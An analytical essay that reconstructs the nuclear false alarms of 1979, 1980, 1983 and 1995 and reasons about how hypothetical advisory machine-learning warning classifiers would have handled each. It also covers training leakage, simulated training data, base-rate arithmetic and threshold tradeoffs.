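# Replaying the nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1995 against machine-learning warning systems

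## How missile warning works and what went wrong in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a ballistic missile attack while the missiles are in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War to give their leaders time to protect their forces and, if they chose, to retaliate. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine offshore can take much less, so a warning has to go out within minutes, sometimes on poor evidence. Some warnings are false alarms, issued when there is no attack.

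Four false alarms have left a usable public record: those of November 1979 and June 1980 in the United States, September 1983 in the Soviet Union and January 1995 in Russia. Each time, people examined the warning and concluded that no attack was under way. Engineers can now train a program on examples to do part of that job. Such a program might have rejected all four alarms, as the people did, or it might have confirmed one with high confidence, passed the case to a human, or received no data about the fault. The original sensor data are not public, so nobody can run the experiment, and any account of what the program would have done has to be reconstructed from the technical record. That account depends largely on where the error entered the warning chain, which runs from the rocket motor to the president.

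### From the rocket motor to the command post

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divided the American system into sensors, then computers and communication links, then command posts.

Infrared satellites react first, by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the American satellites, called the Defense Support Program, do this. The satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of roughly 6,000 infrared detectors across the image of the Earth. Each detector records the brightness of successive patches of ground, each about a kilometre across. The designers chose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most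 of the sunlight reflected from the ground and from low clouds. Digital filters then remove the slowly varying part of the background, and the satellite transmits only signals that exceed a fixed threshold. The system also compares each bright patch with the readings ten seconds earlier and later. In that time a real missile has usually moved into another patch, while most natural sources have hardly moved. All this filtering delays detection by about a minute, because the missile has to climb 10 to 15 kilometres before its plume shows.

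Ground radars come next. They send out radio waves and pick up the echoes from solid objects, so they can follow a missile or warhead after its motor stops burning. In the American system of 1980, PAVE PAWS radars would have detected submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would have detected intercontinental missiles several minutes after that, and another radar would have tracked them in the last phase of flight.

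The order matters because of a rule that engineers call dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should confirm an attack before anyone believes it. Hart and Goldwater described it as a fundamental design feature of the system and a cross-check on ambiguous data. The reasoning is that what fools one kind of sensor seldom fools the other. A bright cloud can resemble a rocket plume in the infrared, but it does not produce a missile track on radar. Conversely, in October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system generated a false report of a launch and an impact. The rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. The rule delays confirmation, though, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

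Sensor data then went to computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions there. One segment, the NORAD Computer System, processed the warning data and displayed the results. Another, the communications segment, handled incoming and outgoing messages, including their formatting and routing. The auditors considered it the system's most critical element because everything passed through it.

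Message links ran from Cheyenne Mountain to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. NORAD sent messages over these links continuously to confirm that they worked. When there was nothing to report, the messages contained only filler.

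The other command posts did not depend wholly on NORAD, because the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare the sensors' reports with the output of NORAD's computers. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, which passed the processed result to the other posts. Using two kinds of sensor, known as "dual phenomenology", protects against a sensor that misreads nature. The term can hide the fact that this does not protect against a faulty computer or cable further down the chain unless someone at the far end can still consult the sensors.

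### Who assessed a warning

Hart and Goldwater stressed that trained people evaluated the data at every step, and that only these people, not computers, could direct any action. When the data were ambiguous or pointed to a real threat, the command posts followed a fixed three-level procedure for conferring.

The lowest level was the missile display conference. Duty officers at the four command posts compared their data, and the conference ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If the commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to protect the forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, brought in the President, and nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

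An ordinary case from March 1980 illustrates the middle level. Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual. But in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told President Carter's national security adviser that the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference, even though the launch was real and only that missile's destination was uncertain.

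Some protective measures did not require a conference. At the time of the June 1980 alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. This rule guarded against losing the bombers on the ground, but it also meant that a false alarm had effects well before anyone had finished assessing it.

The Soviet chain had more links. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since hardly any documents are available. In 1983 a command centre at Serpukhov-15, near Moscow, ran the warning satellites. It reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment and passed the warning to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces. From there it went to the General Staff, whose duty officer could set up a conference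 call with the political and military leaders. Some alarms seem to have travelled up this chain automatically, with the human assessments following.

The leaders could then do less than popular accounts suggest. They could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. Procedure then required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks the system's basic operation probably stayed the same in Russia, although recent Russian doctrine explicitly mentions launching on warning.

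Soviet planners also wanted two layers of sensors. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traced the idea to a 1972 draft design that combined satellites and radars, which relied on different physics. The first Soviet satellites could detect a burning motor only against the black of space, so they viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at 15 minutes at most with radars and perhaps 30 with satellites. If those figures are right, a Soviet satellite alarm could stand for about 15 minutes before any radar could support or contradict it. In a later paper, Podvig argues that without radars stationed far forward, the satellites did not really lengthen the time available for a decision.

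### Classifiers, old and learned

In the 1970s, something close to a classifier already processed missile-warning data before people judged it. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, with a score for each. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites set off the warning process when the system compared an infrared signature, the characteristic pattern of infrared light that a missile gives off, with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. Sorting signals by whether they resemble a Soviet missile is a form of classification, though the senators did not describe how the comparison worked or whether it produced a numerical score.

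On the Soviet side, a computer algorithm rather than an officer raised the alarm of 1983. The evidence that computers also raised the alarm at the Russian radars in 1995 is weaker. Forden and colleagues called it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to sound an alarm on certain patterns of speed, altitude and separating parts, but they inferred this from physics, and Russia has not published it.

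The older systems were already automated, so the replays replace one kind of automatic rule with another. As far as published accounts show, engineers wrote the older rules by hand to subtract the background, apply a threshold and check whether the bright patch had moved. A classifier is "learned" if its rules come from labelled examples instead. Its builders collect many recorded inputs, such as stretches of infrared data, and label each one "launch" or "no launch". A training procedure then runs the program on these examples and adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, to bring its scores closer to the labels. Nobody writes in a rule that missiles move and clouds mostly do not. If that difference helps to separate the examples, training will tend to pick it up, along with any other regularity that helps, including ones that no engineer would have chosen.

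After training, the program gives each new input a score for every class. With two classes, a single number between 0 and 1 is enough, and a higher number means the input looks more like a launch. The designers must also choose a threshold, the score above which an alarm sounds. A harmless input that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a real launch that scores below it is a missed attack.

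Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers test a classifier on 100 recorded launches and 1,000 harmless signals. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100 launches but also 40 of the harmless signals. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false alarms to 3, but the classifier then misses 6 launches. No threshold removes both errors unless the scores of the two groups do not overlap. The senators described the same difficulty in the 1980 system, which had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and called the balance "a continuing problem". Learning from examples can reduce the overlap, but engineers must still trade missed launches against false alarms.

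A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of a launch. It does only if the system is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Engineers have to measure calibration separately.

The difference between a launch and an attack matters in all four cases. A satellite can at most establish that a rocket motor is burning. Whether the rocket is part of an attack depends on where it is heading, how many others are in the air, and what else people know about the day's events. The Kuril launches of March 1980 were real and were correctly detected, but they were not an attack. A program that is excellent at recognising launches could therefore still contribute to a false alarm.

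### Where the four errors entered

Hart and Goldwater sorted false indications into two groups. Some begin with a real physical event that resembles a missile too closely to ignore. Others occur when a computer or communications device fails and nothing has happened outside. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that such equipment failures sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 belong to the second group, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 belong to the first.

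On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely displayed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents, attributes the false alarm to software for testing the computers that had passed into the live warning display. It corrects early press reports that blamed an employee for loading the wrong tape, and notes that NORAD's commander later acknowledged his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

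On 3 June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon received indications of missile launches that no sensor had detected. Investigators traced them to a faulty chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's results into messages. The chip randomly replaced zeros with 2s. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. In their reconstruction, Forden and colleagues attribute the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds near a missile base in Montana.

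On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Black Brant XII, a large rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. In some respects its flight resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators.

| False alarm | Cause | Where the error entered | How firm the account is |
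|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack data | NORAD's processing computers | Source of the data documented; exact route unexplained |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | Failed chip | Message link from NORAD to the other command posts | Documented by an engineering investigation |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Infrared satellite and the software that processed its signal | Software fault reported second-hand; role of clouds a published inference |
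| 25 January 1995, Russia | Research rocket resembling a Trident | Identification of a real radar track, without the launch notice | Launch and detection documented; resemblance and lost notice published inferences |

The third column implies limits on what any classifier could have achieved, though this is an inference from the layout of the chain and not a finding in the sources. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars correctly showed no attack, so a program that read only their data would have had nothing to reject. A program that read only the finished messages would have had little to go on besides the false data. In 1983 the error began at the satellite, the first link in the chain, so a program there would have received the misleading light itself. In 1995 the radar tracked a real rocket. A notice from Norway would have settled the matter, but no sensor could have supplied it.

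## What the hypothetical warning classifier is and what counts as passing the test

The four errors entered the warning chain at different points, so what a classifier would have done with each depends on its position in the chain and the data it received. The replays therefore use three hypothetical classifiers. One reads a single sensor, another works at the warning centre that receives data from all the sensors, and the third works at a command post further along the chain. All three only advise, with every output going to a person, and none can alert a bomber crew or send an order.

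### Three hypothetical systems

The sensor classifier reads raw data from one satellite or one radar. From a satellite, it receives the brightness of a suspicious patch and its surroundings over successive sweeps, along with the time and the satellite's position. From a radar, it receives the strength, direction, range and speed of each echo. It has no access to other sensors or to announcements of planned launches. It classifies each event as "missile", "other rocket" (a space launcher or research rocket) or "no rocket". There is no "attack" class because a single sensor cannot measure intentions.

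The classifier's builders could train it mostly on real recordings. The American Defense Support Program satellites began watching for launches in 1970. They detected missiles in Iraq in 1991, as well as forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). Recordings of the fires and eruptions would make good examples of "no rocket".

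The fusion classifier runs in the warning centre's processing computers and receives data from every satellite and radar. It also receives a list of which sensors are working and where each is pointing, since an empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only if the radar is switched on and the missiles should already be above its horizon. Its classes are "attack", "launch without attack" and "no launch". The second would include the Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands in March 1980. Because the classifier runs in those computers, it receives anything that enters them in the format of sensor data as sensor data, even if no sensor produced it.

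The message classifier sits at a command post such as the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC). It reads only the processed messages that the warning centre sends there, which report details such as the number of missiles detected, and it can compare each message with earlier ones. Unlike SAC's duty officers, it cannot check any sensor directly. Its two possible outputs are "attack" and "no attack", and its builders would train it on years of routine messages plus messages from exercises and tests.

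In each system, the class scores add up to 1. If the highest score is at least 0.9, the system returns that class. Otherwise it abstains, giving no class and passing the case to a person. The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would turn some abstentions into answers or the reverse.

| System | What it reads | Classes | Source of its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor classifier | Raw data from one satellite or radar | Missile; other rocket; no rocket | Mostly real recordings |
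| Fusion classifier | Data from all sensors, and which of them are working | Attack; launch without attack; no launch | Real recordings, except that every "attack" is simulated |
| Message classifier | Processed messages from the warning centre | Attack; no attack | Real routine messages; exercises and tests for "attack" |

### How close real systems come

In 2019, a machine-learning warning classifier seemed some way off. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that nuclear operations had long used automation built on handwritten if-then rules, which often perform poorly in novel situations. They thought risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for such work. That forecast has held up poorly in the United States, at least for sorting sensor data.

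The project most similar to the sensor classifier is the US Space Force's False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. A track is a series of detections that earlier software has joined into one moving object, and a false track has no missile behind it. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes how the program sorts tracks as real or false by analysing dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. The developers used operational logs, and in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the program reportedly removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, but no public announcement appears to confirm that the software entered service. The program works one step later than the hypothetical sensor classifier,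 because it receives finished tracks rather than the brightness readings behind them.

The larger programme is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new American ground system for infrared warning satellites. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's second delivery on 23 September 2025. That delivery added the software that processes the satellites' data. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, lists four parts: a common computing framework, the processing software, command and control, and relay ground stations.

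Neither command's announcement mentions machine learning. The public basis for thinking that FORGE uses it is a press release from SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the processing software. SciTec said the delivery had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this made the system much more sensitive, but did not say which functions use learned programs or what they decide. The company had just agreed to a takeover, so it had reason to present the product favourably. Breaking Defense's *Firefly to buy SciTec with eye on Golden Dome* (2025) described FORGE as "sprawling, and troubled". A manager at Northrop Grumman, which is developing the false-track software, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

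FORGE already combines data from several satellites, and in October 2026 SciTec added another source of infrared data from geosynchronous orbit (Griffith, 2026, *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*). The fusion classifier also adds radar data and judges whether the launches amount to an attack. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited proposals for a similar system, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software would merge satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and would issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The request allows for workflows that involve an analyst, that a person only supervises, or that run automatically. Because it is a request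 for proposals, it doesn't show that the Pentagon already has such a system.

None of these announcements describes a learned program that checks the messages arriving at a command post. A language model advising the duty officer would come closest. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) states that people still interpret the incoming data and assess the threat in the present American system, which suggests that they still make the judgement the fusion classifier would make.

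### Training on an attack that nobody has recorded

Militaries have recorded many real missile launches, so the sensor classifier can learn from them what a missile looks like. The fusion and message classifiers have to recognise a nuclear missile attack, which no country has ever suffered, so their builders would have to simulate every example of an attack in the training data.

The people who test warning systems already face this problem. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2012 that the Space-Based Infrared System, the successor to the Defense Support Program, had detected every missile event in its tests, some real and some simulated. The Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats when it tested a later version in 2019, and DOT&E warned that this would limit conclusions about performance against them. In its report on fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still ranked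 realistic imitation of threats and trustworthy simulation among its top five challenges for missile defence as a whole.

Leaving a threat out of a test means engineers don't know how the classifier will respond to it, but leaving it out of training can cause the classifier to give the wrong answer when the threat appears. Engineers who simulate an attack have to decide how many missiles it involves, where they come from and how close together they rise. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the classifier may learn to give a small attack a low score, although nobody intended that.

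Simulation can also teach a classifier the wrong distinction. Suppose every "attack" in the training data came from a simulator and every "no launch" came from a real sensor. Simulated data tend to be cleaner than real data, with fewer dropped readings and less random noise. Training rewards any difference that separates the two groups, so the program might learn to tell simulated from real instead of attack from peace. It would then do very well on its builders' tests, but a real attack, with the usual noise, might score low, while clean simulated data that strayed into a live system might score high. Engineers can reduce the risk by simulating harmless events as well and by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings. Without data from a real attack, however, they cannot check that they have removed the risk or measure how well the "attack" score is calibrated.

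Real data appear to be scarce even in civilian research on detecting small, distant objects in infrared images. One collection in the survey *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) has 142,727 frames, of which 102,077 are simulated. *Exploiting Gaussian Agnostic Representation Learning with Diffusion Priors* (2025) describes experiments that cut a standard training set to 30 and then 10 per cent of its size, and reports that too little data markedly lowers detection accuracy. These images are not missile-warning data, so the results apply to the replays only by analogy, and militaries may hold far larger archives.

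### Two training sets, to keep hindsight out

Anyone who builds a warning classifier in 2026 can read that sunlight reflected off clouds caused the 1983 false alarm. If the builders put recordings of those reflections into the training data and label them "no rocket", the classifier will probably reject them in a replay. Machine-learning engineers call this overlap between training and test data "leakage". The result would show that a classifier can learn to handle a known fault, but it would reveal little about whether it can handle an unknown one, as a warning system must.

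Each replay therefore runs twice, using the same modern learning method on different training data. The period training set contains only what the country's own warning system could have recorded by the day before the incident. The present-day training set contains everything up to December 2026, including recordings of the incident and whatever investigators learned from it. Nobody could have built such a program in 1979, but the replay tests how a learned classifier handles a surprise, which requires only that the data be old. The period run determines whether the classifier passes, while the present-day run shows how much hindsight helps.

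Both runs assume that the operators kept all their raw data and labelled them correctly. This assumption favours the classifier, since no public evidence shows that either superpower did so. If a classifier fails even under this assumption, missing archives cannot explain the failure.

A country's records also fit only its own sensors. The first Soviet satellites looked for missiles against black space, while the Defense Support Program satellites looked for them against the Earth, so American recordings would have been a poor guide to what a Soviet satellite saw in 1983. A country's own sensors also change over time. Albon reported on 1 October 2026 that the Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, ending more than half a century of service. Their recordings could still be used for training, but no satellite of that design will produce more. DOT&E found that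 the first of their successors in geosynchronous orbit looked at each location twice as often, which gave analysts more data points for identifying the type of missile. A present-day training set is therefore larger than a period one, but some of the additional data comes from instruments unlike those in the replay.

Leakage can also come through the design. Adding a class called "sunlight on cloud" or "faulty chip" builds hindsight into the program, even if the training data are strictly of the period. So the inputs and classes stay the same in every replay and in both runs. Some hindsight remains, because the satellite version of the sensor classifier receives the time and the satellite's position, from which it could calculate the angle of the Sun. Someone who knew nothing about 1983 might not have thought that angle important, but engineers need both inputs anyway to locate a launch.

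### The four verdicts

Each replay ends in one of four verdicts. A classifier "rejects" a false alarm if the misleading data reach it and it returns a class that would stop the alarm, such as "no rocket" or "launch without attack". It "abstains" if no score reaches 0.9. It "confirms" if it returns "attack" or, for the sensor classifier, "missile". It "misses" if the fault lies outside its input data.

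People could easily confuse a miss with a rejection, because the screen may show the same words for both. During the false alarm of June 1980, a sensor classifier on an American satellite would have returned "no rocket" throughout, which was correct and might have reassured a duty officer. But the failed chip was further down the chain, so the classifier would have given the same output on any quiet night. That output shouldn't count as a rejection, because the classifier never received the false evidence.

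The test for telling the two apart is whether the classifier's input would change if the fault were removed. If the input would stay the same, the verdict is a miss, however accurate the output. A person could still notice that the classifier showed no attack while the alarm did, and conclude that something was wrong with the equipment, but then the person, not the classifier, has rejected the alarm. The same test applies to programs that look for faults. Agahi mentions proposals for AI that would detect malfunctions from unusual patterns in sensor readings. In June 1980 the sensor readings were normal, so such a program would also have needed access to the message link.

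The classifier passes if it rejects the alarm on the period run and bases that rejection on a feature of the data that a real attack would be unlikely to show. Rejection alone is not enough, because a program that always returned "no attack" would reject all four false alarms and still be useless. Sodders's account of the false-track project likewise reports both the false tracks removed and the real events kept.

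Confirming the alarm is a failure. A miss is neither a pass nor a failure, though a system that misses has offered no protection in that case. Abstention counts as a partial pass. People reached the right conclusion in all four cases, so leaving the decision to them would have done no harm beyond the time it took, but a classifier that abstains whenever the data look slightly odd doesn't help its operators. Abstention therefore counts for more if the same classifier would have answered confidently on an ordinary day.

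### What a replay can settle without the raw data

A sceptic could fairly object that the exercise is guesswork. The satellite and radar recordings are secret or lost, nobody has built the three classifiers, and a learned program's output can change because of details too small for any historian to recover. The sceptic would conclude that we can't know the verdict without being able to compute a score.

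Some verdicts, however, do not depend on the score. A sensor classifier misses the fault of June 1980 whatever its design, training data or threshold, because the failed chip did not affect the classifier's input. The chip's location is enough to determine this verdict.

If a false alarm and a real attack would have produced identical messages, no program that reads only those messages can tell them apart, because it has to give the same answer to both. More training data or a better algorithm would not help. The message classifier can therefore tell a false alarm from an attack only if the false messages differed in some way from those a real attack would have produced. The historical record can sometimes show whether they did, since officials described what appeared on the displays.

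The objection still applies to 1983 and 1995, when a sensor classifier would have had to classify data that are now secret. Physicists have worked out what each sensor probably recorded. Their reconstructions can indicate which verdict is more likely, but cannot establish the score the classifier would have given.

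## Why an accurate classifier still produces mostly false alarms

Missile attacks are so rare that a classifier can be right about nearly every case and still usually be wrong when it reports an attack. Even if someone recovered the 1983 satellite data, a high score computed from them would therefore not by itself make an attack likely. The same arithmetic applies to handwritten rules and human officers.

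### From accuracy to the chance of an attack

Engineers usually describe a classifier's accuracy with two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of real attacks that it labels "attack", and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it labels the same way. A commander who sees the label "attack" needs to know the probability that an attack is under way. Calculating that probability also requires the base rate, which is the share of the cases the classifier judges that are real attacks.

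Bayes' rule combines these numbers, most simply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds express the base rate, and the posterior odds also take into account the evidence in the present case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none. For a classifier's output of "attack", this ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply this rule to attack detection in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. The probability of an attack exceeds 50 per cent only if the likelihood ratio is larger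 than the prior odds against an attack.

People often ignore the base rate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial life, in which a program with a 0.1 per cent error rate sorts a million radio signals, 10 of them artificial. An astronomer who ignores the base rate will be 99.9 per cent sure that any flagged signal is artificial. But the program will flag about 1,000 natural signals along with the 10 artificial ones, so a flagged signal has only about a 1 per cent chance of being artificial.

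### How many warnings there were to judge

For missile warning, the base rate depends partly on how many events the system has to evaluate. Hart and Goldwater reported that American command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over the same 18 months there were four threat assessment conferences, none of which concerned an attack. They were prompted by the rocket body at Mount Hebo, the simulated attack data, the Kuril launches and the failed chip.

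Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's figures for a longer period.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
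| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats increased almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the growth to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The counts of zero threat assessment conferences after 1980 do not show that false data had stopped arriving. By 1985, according to Marsh, a NORAD commander whose sensor site reported no launch would probably stop the procedure and look for a fault before calling such a conference. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony, also reports that false events continued after NORAD's repairs.

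### A worked example

Suppose the fusion classifier had classified all 147 possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980. For illustration, assume a 1 per cent chance of a Soviet attack during those 18 months, a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

An attack would account for one of the 147 evaluations, so the chance that any given evaluation concerns an attack is 0.01 divided by 147, or 1 in 14,700. This makes the prior odds 1 to 14,699. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 15, or a probability of about 6 per cent.

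Ten thousand such periods would contain 1.47 million evaluations and 100 attacks. The classifier would catch 99 of the attacks and raise about 1,470 false alarms, so only 99 of its roughly 1,569 alarms would be real.

This classifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and at the pace of those 18 months it would raise a false alarm only about once in ten years. Its operators would probably consider it reliable. But when it did return "attack", even after years of correctly reporting no attack, the odds would still be about 15 to 1 that the alarm was false.

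The 1 per cent chance of attack over the 18 months is the weakest assumption, because nobody can measure it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. Standley and colleagues used two centuries of wars between states to estimate an 8.8 per cent annual chance of an attack on NATO. That estimate is a poor guide to a surprise missile strike, because it counts wars of every size, almost all fought without nuclear weapons. If the chance of attack over the 18 months were 10 per cent, the probability that an alarm was real would rise from 6 to 40 per cent. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, that probability would fall to 0.7 per cent.

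Changing the false-positive rate has just as large an effect. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the probability that an alarm is real would also be 40 per cent, and at a rate of 1 per cent it would be 0.7 per cent. Sensitivity hardly matters, since a classifier that caught every attack would raise the probability only from 6.3 to 6.4 per cent. The number of cases matters more. At the 1983 pace there would have been about 380 evaluations in 18 months, and with the same 1 per cent chance of attack, each alarm would be only 2.5 per cent likely to be real. More sensitive sensors can therefore make an alarm less credible by sending the classifier more cases, unless the classifier improves as well.

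### Crises, training data and second sensors

The base rate also changes with world events. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's research on how NORAD accounted for this. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior.

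American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In a crisis of that length, with eight possible threats to evaluate and a 5 per cent chance of attack, the same output from the same classifier would mean an 86 per cent chance of a real attack. This reasoning is sound if the 5 per cent is right, but if fear or bad intelligence has inflated that estimate, the 86 per cent is inflated too, and the sensors do not correct the error. Blair saw a danger that one false alarm during high tension could convince NORAD of an attack.

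A classifier may also learn a base rate from its training data. Its builders have no real attacks to train it on, so they can simulate as many as they like. If half the training examples are attacks, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 at that base rate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At the worked example's base rate of 1 in 14,700, the same score would mean a chance of about 1 in 1,600 that the attack is real. Engineers can correct the scores for a more realistic base rate, but they have to choose one. At 1 in 14,700, a corrected score of 0.9 would require a likelihood ratio of about 132,000. A result of "confirms" in a replay is therefore only the classifier's output, which may be far from the probability of an attack.

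A warning system can report a misleading level of certainty even without machine learning. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) recounts that on 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system.

Adding a second sensor can help far more than slightly improving the first. If two classifiers read different kinds of sensor and err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the worked example, if both have a ratio of 990, alarms from both would raise the chance of a real attack from 6 per cent to more than 98 per cent. Marsh made a related calculation for American launch policy, assuming one serious false alarm a year. The expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year if a president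 were willing to launch on a single unconfirmed detection, but for alarms about intercontinental missiles it would be at least 19,467 years if two alarms had to overlap for at least three minutes.

Marsh's result assumes that the two systems' false alarms are independent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cautions that two sources may not be fully independent unless analysts understand where their errors come from. Suppose a shared fault makes the second classifier repeat one in every hundred of the first one's false alarms. The second likelihood ratio then falls from 990 to 99, and the chance of a real attack falls to 87 per cent. Repeated detections by the same satellite may add even less evidence, since one cause, such as sunlight on clouds, can produce them all.

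### What a stricter threshold costs

The designers could require a higher score before the classifier returns "attack". That would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more attacks.

The number of attacks a stricter threshold would miss depends on how the scores are distributed. A common textbook model assumes that scores for harmless cases and attacks follow two bell curves of equal width. The worked example's sensitivity and false-positive rate determine the distance between the curves, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of raising the threshold. These figures are also illustrative, and again assume a 1 per cent chance of attack in 18 months.

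| Chance that an "attack" output is right | False-positive rate needed | Average time between false alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 16,000 | 160 years | 6 in 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 155,000 | 1,600 years | 15 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 2.1 million | 21,000 years | 30 in 100 |

A classifier whose alarms were 99 per cent likely to be real would miss nearly a third of attacks. The lower rows are also the least reliable, because they depend on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where a real program's scores might be quite different. One unfamiliar kind of harmless event with very high scores would be enough to make them wrong. In the hypothetical systems, the classifiers only advise, so people at the command posts could still consult the sensors if a classifier missed an attack. However, the missed warning might reassure them while an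 attack was under way.

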